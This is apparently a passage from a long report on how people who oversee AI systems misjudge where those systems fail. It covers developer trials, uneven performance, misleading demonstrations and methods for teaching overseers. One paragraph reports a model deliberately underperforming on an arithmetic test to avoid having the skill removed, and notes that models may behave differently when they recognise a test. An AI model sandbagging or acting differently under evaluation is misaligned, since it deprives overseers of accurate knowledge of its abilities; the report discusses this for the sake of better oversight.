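| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The developers thought their work had taken a fifth less time with AI, when it had taken about a fifth more. Because the study included so few people, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

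The time a tool saves isn't a measure of how often it is right, since a developer may lose an hour correcting work that turns out well. But the developers seem to have known roughly which tasks suited the AI, even though they were wrong about whether it was helping overall. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. The less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one comparison in such a small sample.

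The people who predicted ChatGPT's answers to mathematics questions made the opposite mistake. They were right about its average performance but wrong about which questions it would fail. An overseer needs to know both. If the manager can rank her firm's jobs by how well they suit the system, she knows which to hand over first, but she also needs to know how well it does them to decide where to stop.

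The difference probably comes partly from what each group knew. The mathematics participants judged an unfamiliar system by how hard they found the questions. The developers knew their projects thoroughly, and many had used AI for such work before. Several said AI helped most with work that was new to them and least in the parts of a project they knew best, and the measured times were consistent with this.

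The developers could ignore the AI whenever they liked, yet they kept using it even though it slowed them down. Their optimism is one explanation. Another is that the work felt easier, as some of them reported. A person may sensibly accept a longer job that takes less concentration. A few also said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was productive. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor.

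Studies that only record reliance generally can't show whether people still trust the system. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which feedback can fail to improve how people use AI. It may leave their stated belief unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing what they do. A manager who keeps sending deposits to an AI system after several mistakes might still trust it, or might have stopped trusting it but have no one else to do the work. A log of her requests would look the same in both cases.

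### The second trial

These tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, and METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement. The new trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, and the new ones 4% less. A small slowdown is still possible for both groups.

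METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low because the study was missing certain developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

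Suppose that AI halves the time needed for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, it saves 17% of her time. If she keeps half of the tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. Like a supplier's list of successes, the sample is misleading because of how it was selected, but here the selection makes AI look worse.

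METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, developers' belief that AI saved them time may have become true because the tools improved, without the developers learning anything.

### Does experience improve people's predictions?

The developers in the first trial had plenty of evidence that the AI made mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code. Yet their estimate of the time it saved fell only from 24% before the tasks to 20% after the study. They also didn't get faster with practice, at least over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, when more experienced users were slowed down about as much as beginners. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI, but may have been unusual in other ways.

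Their estimates may have been slow to change because a developer who finishes a job with AI in two hours doesn't find out how long it would have taken without AI. The manager has the same problem if she wants to know whether the system saves her staff time. She can more easily learn whether its deposit calculations are right, since someone can work out the correct figure and compare.

Experience can make estimates worse. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with a total of 2,691 people, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, people predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 56 seconds per task, but the actual saving was about 8 seconds, which could be due to chance. They correctly predicted how long they would take on their own, but they expected to take 43 seconds with AI and actually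 took 86. They spent more than half of that time writing the request, which they may have forgotten to count.

In another of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had begun with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less inclined to agree that the new tasks would be quicker without it, although easy tasks in the earlier study had taken about 10 seconds longer with AI. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come from having used the AI, not from already liking it. But those who began with AI had used it for only two small tasks in one session, so the study can't show what months of use would do.

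METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast, and put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Those who had used AI tools for longer reported bigger gains, but the reason is unclear. They may have learned to use the tools well, people who gain a lot from AI may be the ones who keep using it, or longer-term users may overestimate more. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

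METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of the earlier trial, in which developers misjudged how the tools affected their speed. That would suggest that learning a measured result improves people's estimates more than using the tools does. However, METR also notes that its staff may do different work or may have given the earlier result too much weight.

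The trivia experiment fits this explanation, because participants who saw their AI partner's scores quickly made better estimates. Experience seems to help most when people soon get clear feedback on each prediction. Office work often lacks such feedback. For example, nobody scores a letter to a tenant, and a mistake in a lease may go unnoticed for a year.

Overseers also control how many results they see. Suppose the system gets 10% of the firm's letters wrong. The manager reads all of the first 100 and finds 10 with mistakes. Then she gets busy, reads only 20 of the next 100, and finds 2. If she counts the 80 unread letters as correct, the error rate appears to have fallen from 10% to 2%, though it is still 10% among the letters she read.

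Some evidence suggests that people check less as they become more confident in an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 319 office professionals and other knowledge workers reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confident they were in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they had done. This is only a correlation, and people may reasonably be both more confident and less critical when the task is easy.

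Long use could also weaken the skill that checking requires. Margondai and colleagues report a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics have pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't clearly decline, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. An overseer who does lose skill will catch fewer of a system's errors and may conclude that the system has improved.

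## Which habits mislead when AI errors are the subject

Experience may do little to correct an overseer's expectations, so it matters whether her initial habits of inference suit AI systems. Each habit is sound under some condition, but most of these conditions depend on which tasks a system gets wrong, and the overseer usually can't know that in advance.

### Similar tasks

Jagged performance doesn't by itself make similarity a bad guide. In the model that the economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes, all tasks lie along a line. The system knows the right answer at scattered points. For any task between two of these points, it estimates the answer from the known answers on either side, which is called interpolation. The right answer drifts at random along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers, and the possible difference grows with distance.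 For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of the gap. In a gap of length 8, it is 2 in the middle but only about 0.5 at half a unit from either end. Because the error changes smoothly, the system will probably do well on a task very close to one it handled well. An overseer who could see this line would be right to generalise by similarity.

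She could still be misled by an average. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, with spans that sag more the longer they are. Suppose 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 2 of every 10 metres on a short span, so the average span under her feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A walker who averages over the distance she covers gets 6.8 metres, because 80% of her walk is on the longer spans. If she refuses to cross when her average is above 6 metres, she will wrongly decide to cross if she relies on the engineer's figure. Doubling the number of pylons would halve the spans to 1 and 4 metres and her average to 3.4, but she would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer spans. Likewise, a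 better model can make smaller errors everywhere while its performance remains just as uneven.

This calculation assumes that requests are spread evenly along the line. If developers have put most of the known points where most requests fall, ordinary users' requests will mostly fall on short spans, and the engineer's average may even be too pessimistic.

The lettings manager can't see the system's line, so she relies on her own idea of which tasks are close together. Gans's users do the same when they learn where a system is reliable, and he notes that their idea may be wrong. Suppose the system succeeds at 98% of the tasks that are close, on its own line, to one it has already done well, and at 80% of all others. If 90% of the tasks that look to the manager like one it has done well are also close for the system, she should expect a 96% success rate on the next such task. If only 30% are,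 she should expect 85%, which means nearly four times as many failures.

A model can do well on one task and worse on another that people see as nearly identical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by only a few words. One question in each pair has an unstated obstacle and the other doesn't. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, reversed the action that people recommended, since a lamp is easy to carry. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time when there was an obstacle. When there wasn't, it still answered as if there were one 18% of the time. The other nine models did so 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for people, although the people's answers had also helped to decide which questions to keep. An overseer who saw only the correct answer about the couch would overestimate the model's chance of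 answering correctly about the lamp.

The gap can be much larger. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine models on legal cases that fell under either the new or the old version of a statute. All nine got more than 70% of the new-law cases right and less than 25% of the old-law ones. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models also did worse on the old law. A dispute about a tenancy that began before the law changed may look like any other to the manager, especially if the tenant's letter is about the same broken boiler.

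Similarity can also make an overseer too cautious. After a bad result, she may avoid every task that seems similar, including ones the system does well. In Gans's model, a user who avoids a region of tasks gets no new evidence about it, so she doesn't benefit from even a large improvement there until she tries it again.

### Typical tasks

A typical task deserves extra weight if it represents most of the work. If nine in ten of the firm's letters are routine, the manager should care most about how the system handles routine letters.

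The tasks people think of as typical may not be the ones they most often need done. Someone who wants to test a system's medical knowledge will probably describe a textbook case, and someone testing its legal knowledge may set an exam question. Textbook cases and exam questions are also common in the text developers use to train language models. A system may therefore succeed on them because of practice it hasn't had with the rest of the subject.

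The trick questions in *BrainBench* show how uneven AI performance can be within what people call common sense. Eight models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth but only 40% in each of the two hardest categories. According to *BrainBench*, the models probably did well on growth because their training text contains many classic puzzles about it, such as the one about lily pads that double in number every day.

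*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found that AI performance differed widely between professional fields. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55% to 85% on tasks in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The paper attributes this partly to training, which covers work close to programming far more than specialised professional work. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the education tasks may simply have been harder. Either way, an overseer who had seen only the mathematics tasks would expect too much of the same model on education tasks.

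The way people present a task can matter as much as its subject. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified the medical problem in 95% of cases in the laboratory. When members of the public described the same kind of case in conversation, accuracy fell below 35%. Correct advice on what to do, such as calling a doctor, fell from about 56% to 44% of cases. People may have caused part of this drop by leaving out symptoms or misreading the replies. But an overseer needs to predict how the system will do with its actual users, and the laboratory figures would badly mislead her.

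The manager can avoid much of this problem by picking typical examples from her own records. She should also be slow to dismiss a failure because the task was odd. If a system solves a well-known puzzle but fails an unusual version of it, the failure suggests it learned the well-known answer, not the method. People who give little weight to unusual examples would ignore the more informative result.

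### Varied examples

An overseer who doesn't know what makes a system fail is right to vary her examples, since the more ways they differ, the more likely they are to differ in the feature that causes failures. But they may all be alike in that feature even if they differ in every way she notices.

Suppose an overseer has two hypotheses. Under the first, the system gets 95% of all tasks right. Under the second, it gets 95% of text tasks right but only 50% of tasks that involve an image. She asks it four short text questions, about law, chemistry, poetry and history, and it gets them all right. The probability of four successes is 0.95⁴, or 81%, under both hypotheses, so the result doesn't help her choose between them. The diversity effect would still lead her to generalise widely from it, because the questions cover such different subjects.

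If two of the four tasks had involved images, the probability of four correct answers would still be 0.95⁴, or 81%, for a system that is 95% accurate everywhere, but 0.95² × 0.5², or 23%, for one that is only 50% accurate on images. The odds in favour of "95% everywhere" would be (0.95/0.5)², or 3.6 to 1.

| Four tasks, all successful | Odds for "95% everywhere" | Probability, starting from 50% |
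|---|---|---|
| Four text | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three text, one image | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| Two text, two image | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| Four image | 13 to 1 | 93% |

The set in the last row is the least varied but gives the strongest evidence, because every task tests the difference she is unsure about. This holds only while she is confident about text. A single failure on an image would be stronger evidence than any row except the last, since it is ten times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first.

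*Humanity's First Exam* showed that images matter, and they are an easy difference to notice, but other differences are harder to spot. Li and colleagues also gave 14 models a broader set of everyday questions, each with a hidden obstacle, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service, a tool that can't do the job, or an object that has to be at the destination. The models averaged 82% to 93% on the other kinds of obstacle, but 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination. An overseer could test errands involving pharmacies, copy shops and repairs without including any of that kind.

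An overseer should list the ways tasks might differ for the system, such as format, length, the age of the relevant law and whether the request leaves something unsaid. She should vary these before she varies the topic.

### Easy failures and hard successes

Using human difficulty to predict where an AI system will fail has some basis. AI systems fail more often on work that takes people longer, and some studies find the same for questions people find harder. But a failure on an easy task can be a serious warning about harder work or almost irrelevant to it, depending on what the two have in common.

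An error on an easy task is a serious warning when that task is a step in all the hard ones. Every deposit calculation at the lettings office requires counting the days of the tenancy. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the system counts days correctly 99% of the time or 80% of the time. If she then sees it miscount, the chance that the lower figure is right rises to 95%, and the success rate she should expect on day counting falls from about 90% to 81%. Unless a second mistake cancels the first, the system can't get deposits right more often than it counts days right. Her new estimate for deposits should therefore be no higher than 81%, even if the system's legal reasoning impressed her.

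If a system that handles deposits miscounts the steaming mugs in a photograph, its overseer has little reason to change her estimate of its competence, because no deposit depends on that skill. The same is true if the system miscounts days in conversation but the product uses a separate calculator for all its deposit dates.

Seeing an AI system get an easy step right in isolation is weaker evidence about its competence than seeing it get the step wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that made no sense, such as planning to carry water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the problem with numbers that encouraged the models to calculate. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined the task in only 54.8% of cases. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, the models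 usually knew it. The researchers had kept requests that a strong model failed, so the failure rates are much higher than an office would see. Still, a manager who checks that the system knows whether February has 28 days hasn't learned whether it will use that fact in the middle of a long calculation.

Overseers may also struggle to tell whether a system has succeeded at a hard task. On 615 questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% under the standard scoring, but 50.9% when only complete answers counted. An overseer who skims a long, mostly correct analysis may miss a mistake in an easy step, record the hard task as a success, and conclude that the system can surely do easy tasks.

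### Tests made for people

Examiners have long used a few questions to find out whether a person understands a subject. A score from such a test is useful only if the test has construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as measuring the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A test that is valid for people may not be valid for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that designers calibrated these tests on human populations.

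*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains how a few examples can mislead people about an AI system's competence. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same error. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions so that anyone with one of the usual misunderstandings will get at least one wrong. The paper calls the smallest such set a keystone.

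A keystone works for models if they misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. A model that can misunderstand it in other ways may answer the whole keystone correctly without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly said that its lines didn't rhyme.

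When a lettings manager asks a junior to explain notice periods, she treats a good explanation as a sign that the junior can apply them. Suppose half of her juniors understand notice periods. Those juniors have a 95% chance of explaining them well and a 95% chance of applying them correctly, while for the others the chances are 10% and 20%. A good explanation then raises the chance that a junior will get the next notice right from 58% to 88%. Now suppose an AI system also starts with a 58% chance of getting the next notice right, but explains notice periods well 94% of the time whether or not it can apply them. A good explanation from that system leaves the chance at 58%.

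Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at both writing and editing examples. They also classified about 28% of examples wrongly, a failure rate of 55% on a scale where guessing scores 100%. Adding several classification questions to the definition question only slightly improved predictions of how a model would do on further classification questions.

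A critical reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. The criticism is fair, because without a human comparison the results show that a model's good definition is a poor guide to what it can do, but not how much poorer a guide it is than a person's. The reply also argues that the scaling inflates the failure rates, and halves all three. But the paper's table mentions scaling only for classification, so the other two rates should probably stay at 40%. Even so, the reply accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

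All seven models are now old, and it isn't clear how large the gap is in current ones. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a related gap in cancer care, where models showed the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision. The gap ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. A small gap wasn't always a good sign, because Gemini committed more readily and was often wrong.

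In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), AI agents had to keep a business in stock through disruptions to its supply. When a disruption lasted many weeks, the agents still ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly diagnosed it. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, since the agents were more likely to run out in weeks they had diagnosed correctly than in weeks they hadn't. But an overseer who reads only an agent's diagnosis would underestimate how often it runs out of stock.

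The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap. It notes that a model may write out a correct procedure and then fail to follow it, and that having an external program run the procedure can avoid the problem. The manager should therefore ask for worked examples of deposits as well as an explanation of the rules. If the product calculates in code, a correct procedure is much better evidence of competence.

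### Demonstrations, viral failures and recognised tests

All of these habits assume that the overseer's examples are a fair sample, or that she can correct for how they reached her. But someone else has already selected much of what people see of AI.

Launch demonstrations are the most obvious case. They show that a system can do something at least once, which is useful to know about a new ability. In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch someone's hand gestures live and recognise rock, paper, scissors. Google's own account of how it made the video showed that staff had given the model still images of the gestures and a typed hint that it was a game. Viewers who believed the video were generalising from a task the model hadn't done.

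Even an honest demonstration gives almost no evidence of how often a system succeeds. A company that tries 200 tasks will have about 100 successes to choose from if the system is right half the time, and about 190 if it is right 95% of the time. Either number is more than enough to fill a five-minute film.

Widely shared failures have the opposite bias. If people send a chatbot a million requests, they will see about ten ridiculous mistakes if it makes one in every 100,000 requests, and about a thousand if it makes one in every 1,000. Either way, somebody will have a mistake worth posting, so a post hardly helps to distinguish the two rates.

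According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user asked four chatbots in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread to the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two common reactions, which were to see the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent or to blame the question for being unclear.

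Felix Wunderlich, at the AI company Opper, then tested the question systematically in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026). On a single try, 42 of the 53 models wrongly said "walk". When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave mixed answers. The failure was common, but people who think of AI systems as alike would have been wrong about the five that were always right. The question was also harder than it looked, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people who answered it with two buttons and no context chose to drive.

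A correct answer can mislead too. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" to the car wash question on the first try, but only because walking burns calories and, it argued, producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. It used the same argument in the next ten tries and answered "walk" each time. Li and colleagues found something similar when they varied the distance for seven models. Six preferred walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, much as they did for a coffee shop. The seventh always chose driving to the car wash, but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

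The manager can learn from the car wash example that models sometimes miss an unstated requirement, but not how often such requests come up or how often her system gets them wrong. She can check for this mistake in her own work, for example when a tenant asks whether to post or email a set of keys. She shouldn't be much reassured if the supplier fixes the famous example. Zhao calculates that removing 100 software faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents only 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

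Once a question is famous, it also stops being a good test. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, told IBM Think that the car wash question no longer works because models have learned it. That may be true of the exact question, but the weakness remained in July 2026, when Li and colleagues asked models about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models gave the right answer, "drive", only 46% of the time. A manager who tried the famous question and got the right answer could easily conclude that the supplier had solved the problem.

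A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, even if the questions are new. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. Anyone who trusted the score would have underestimated the model's arithmetic. They would overestimate a model that took more care in tests than in ordinary work. Tests are still usually better evidence than demonstrations or viral posts, because the tester chooses the questions and counts every answer, but they predict ordinary work only if the model behaves the same way in both.

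### When each habit is sound

In the table, "derived" marks what follows from a model or a calculation, and "observed" marks what researchers have measured or documented.

| Habit | Sound when | Typical error | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising to similar tasks | Tasks that look alike to the overseer are also close for the system | Too much trust after a success, too little after a failure | Condition derived; mismatches observed | Moderate; the mismatches come from specially built tests |
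| Giving typical tasks more weight | The examples are typical of the overseer's own work, not of exams or textbooks | Too much trust | Uneven scores observed; link to training inferred | Moderate for the uneven scores, weak for the cause |
| Giving varied examples more weight | The examples differ in something that affects the system's errors | Too much trust | Derived | Strong as arithmetic; effect on overseers of language models untested |
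| Treating an easy failure as a warning | The easy step is part of the harder tasks | Too little trust | Condition derived; habit observed | Strong for the condition, moderate for the habit |
| Treating a hard success as proof of easier skills | Human difficulty matches difficulty for the system | Too much trust | Condition derived; habit and mismatches observed | Moderate; the match varies with the model and the task |
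| Taking a good explanation as a sign of skill | The system misunderstands things only in ways that people do | Too much trust | Condition derived; failures observed | Moderate; older models and no human comparison |
| Generalising from a demonstration | The overseer knows how many attempts it took and what the system was given | Too much trust | Derived; one case observed | Strong as arithmetic |
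| Generalising from a viral failure | The overseer knows how often the system fails this way and how often such requests arise | Too little trust | Derived; failure rates on one question observed | Strong as arithmetic |
| Generalising from a test | The system behaves in the test as it does in ordinary work | Either | Observed | Weak; it is unclear how often ordinary test scores are affected |

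## Trials of methods that help overseers predict failures

Few overseers could check the conditions in this table on their own, because they rarely know what makes a system go wrong. Researchers have tried to help by teaching people where a system fails, showing them how confident it is, predicting its failures automatically and making its updates less disruptive. Some of these methods aim to improve overseers' own inferences, as Dreyfuss and Raux did by presenting an AI as a "black box", while others make the prediction for them.

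### Teaching with chosen examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assumed that people generalise by similarity, and tried to use this tendency to teach them when to defer to a system. In their model, an overseer starts with a rule for when to let the system answer. Each example she studies replaces that rule for every task within a certain distance of it. She may apply a lesson too widely or too narrowly, so a computer chooses both the example and the distance.

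The computer needs past tasks with known answers, an estimate of how well people do on each, and a measure of how similar the tasks are. It then works as follows:

1. For each past task, it works out whether the person or the system would do better.
2. It takes one task as a possible example and tries out different distances. For each distance, it counts the errors the overseer would avoid by applying the lesson to everything that close.
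3. It does the same for every other task, and keeps the example and distance that avoid the most errors.
4. It looks for the next example in the same way, taking account of the lessons it has already chosen.

Suppose the lettings manager has the system do all her deposit calculations. A possible example is a tenancy with two rent changes, which her staff would get right and the system would get wrong. The lesson is to give such jobs to her staff.

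| Distance | Jobs covered | Only staff right | Only system right | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Long | 40 | 18 | 22 | −4 |

The computer would choose the medium distance. But Mozannar and colleagues' experiment allowed only distances within which the same decision was best for every task, so the manager would have got the short distance. They proved that, with this restriction, choosing examples one at a time removes at least 63% as many errors as the best set of the same size would, if people learn as the model assumes.

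A single example doesn't show which other tasks its lesson applies to. The researchers therefore added two more examples, one just inside the boundary of those tasks and one just outside it, along with words typical of the tasks inside. Each person then wrote the lesson down in a sentence.

The trial involved 150 American crowd workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people studied nine examples chosen by the new method, and another 50 studied examples chosen by an older one. The last 50 received no teaching but, unlike the others, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

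On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones, the group taught with the new method averaged 58.2, the group taught with the older method 52.9, and the untaught group 57.6. Teaching may have made up for not seeing the AI's answers, but the experiment had no comparison group that got neither teaching nor the AI's answers.

People who had studied the new examples were still poor at choosing which questions to give the AI. They averaged 50.7 on those questions, compared with the 46.7 that choosing at random would have given. On the questions they kept, they scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group.

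Of the 50 people, 25 wrote down the right lessons. Some of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. Those with the right lessons scored 62.8 on average and the rest scored 53.5, though more careful people may have done better at both learning and answering.

It may be harder to teach people about real systems. Mozannar and colleagues first examined one of the best models for this task and found only a few small areas where it tended to fail, which is partly why they simulated an AI instead.

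### Rules in plain language

Half of these people had failed to put the lessons into words, so a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to do it. The team first recorded how 25 people used an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. A program then searched for groups of similar photographs on which these people relied on the AI too much or too little.

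The language model described each group of photographs. The program then looked for photographs outside the group that fitted the description and photographs inside it that didn't, and the model used these to improve its wording. One description began as motorways at night in various weather, and the final version specified that the road was uncongested.

New participants had a lesson on each group, in which they practised on an example, then read a description of the group and whether to rely on the AI for it. Other participants had no lessons but saw a recommendation beside each photograph that belonged to one of the groups. Lessons are meant to change how people judge the AI, whereas recommendations spare them from having to judge it themselves. The researchers repeated the study with GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice exam questions.

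| Who answered | Traffic lights correct | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But people who practised on examples from an older method, with feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%. Practice alone could therefore account for more than half the gain.

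Lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think people may not have needed the lessons, because GPT-3.5's knowledge far exceeded theirs and its explanations sometimes included expressions of uncertainty. Recommendations on their own seemed to make people slower and less accurate, though the fall in accuracy could be due to chance.

### Why teaching about language models is difficult

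In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the lessons had failed with GPT-3.5. They first checked whether language models' errors formed patterns large enough to teach. GPT-3.5 got at least a third of problems wrong in each of five kinds of school mathematics, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was that unreliable in only one kind, which contained 11.2% of its errors. If this holds for other models, overseers of stronger models will have fewer failures to worry about, but a short list of warnings will cover a smaller share of them.

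The lessons may also have been inaccurate. The 2023 method's automatic descriptions averaged no more than 3.25 on a 1-to-5 scale of how well they matched known patterns of failure. Showing GPT-4o the questions a model had failed and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

Stringham and colleagues argued that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing, because someone may correctly predict that the AI will fail on a question and still not know the answer, so the lesson won't improve her score. They therefore gave 20 people the lessons from 2023 and asked them when they would use the AI, not to answer the questions themselves. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures.

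This evidence is encouraging but weak. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, they answered the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no control group that answered them twice without being taught. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that none of the lessons covered, so some of the improvement may have come from a general change in people's willingness to use the AI.

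Accuracy fell in four of the subjects, most sharply on moral scenarios, where it dropped from 64% to 12%. People seem to have applied lessons to questions that the lessons didn't really cover. A manager who learns that the system is bad at "complex tenancies" has the same difficulty, because she must still decide which tenancies are complex for the system.

### Showing the system's confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which can serve as a measure of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compares this measure with people's confidence in the same answers. It uses the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a manager is 95% confident in a set of answers and 80% of them are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

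The gap was much larger for people who had read the models' ordinary explanations than for the models' own probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident. The models were overconfident too, so an overseer who adopted a model's confidence would still trust it somewhat too much.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help an overseer decide which answers to check. Suppose the system gets 80 of 100 answers right:

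| What the manager believes | Calibration error | Wrong answers found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a 95% chance of being right | 15 points | 8 |
| Every answer has an 80% chance | 0 | 8 |
| 60 answers have a 95% chance and 40 have a 57.5% chance, and she is right about both groups | 0 | 17 |

A general warning that the system makes mistakes might move her from the first row to the second. To reach the third, she needs a signal that differs between good and bad answers, a property called discrimination.

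In the version of their study published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues report that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the wording of an explanation reflected the model's own confidence, people's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With this method, the overseer still makes the final judgement, but the model's estimate replaces much of her own inference.

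### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, replace the overseer's sense of similarity and difficulty with measurements. Their method, ADeLe, rates a task's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

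Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and examples of each level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those five people settled on for a sample of the questions.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they used only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They calculated the share the model got right at each level and fitted a falling curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

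In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3 on this scale. If they had repeated the hardest questions many times, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike an average score, a profile of such abilities can therefore be useful to offices whose work differs in difficulty.

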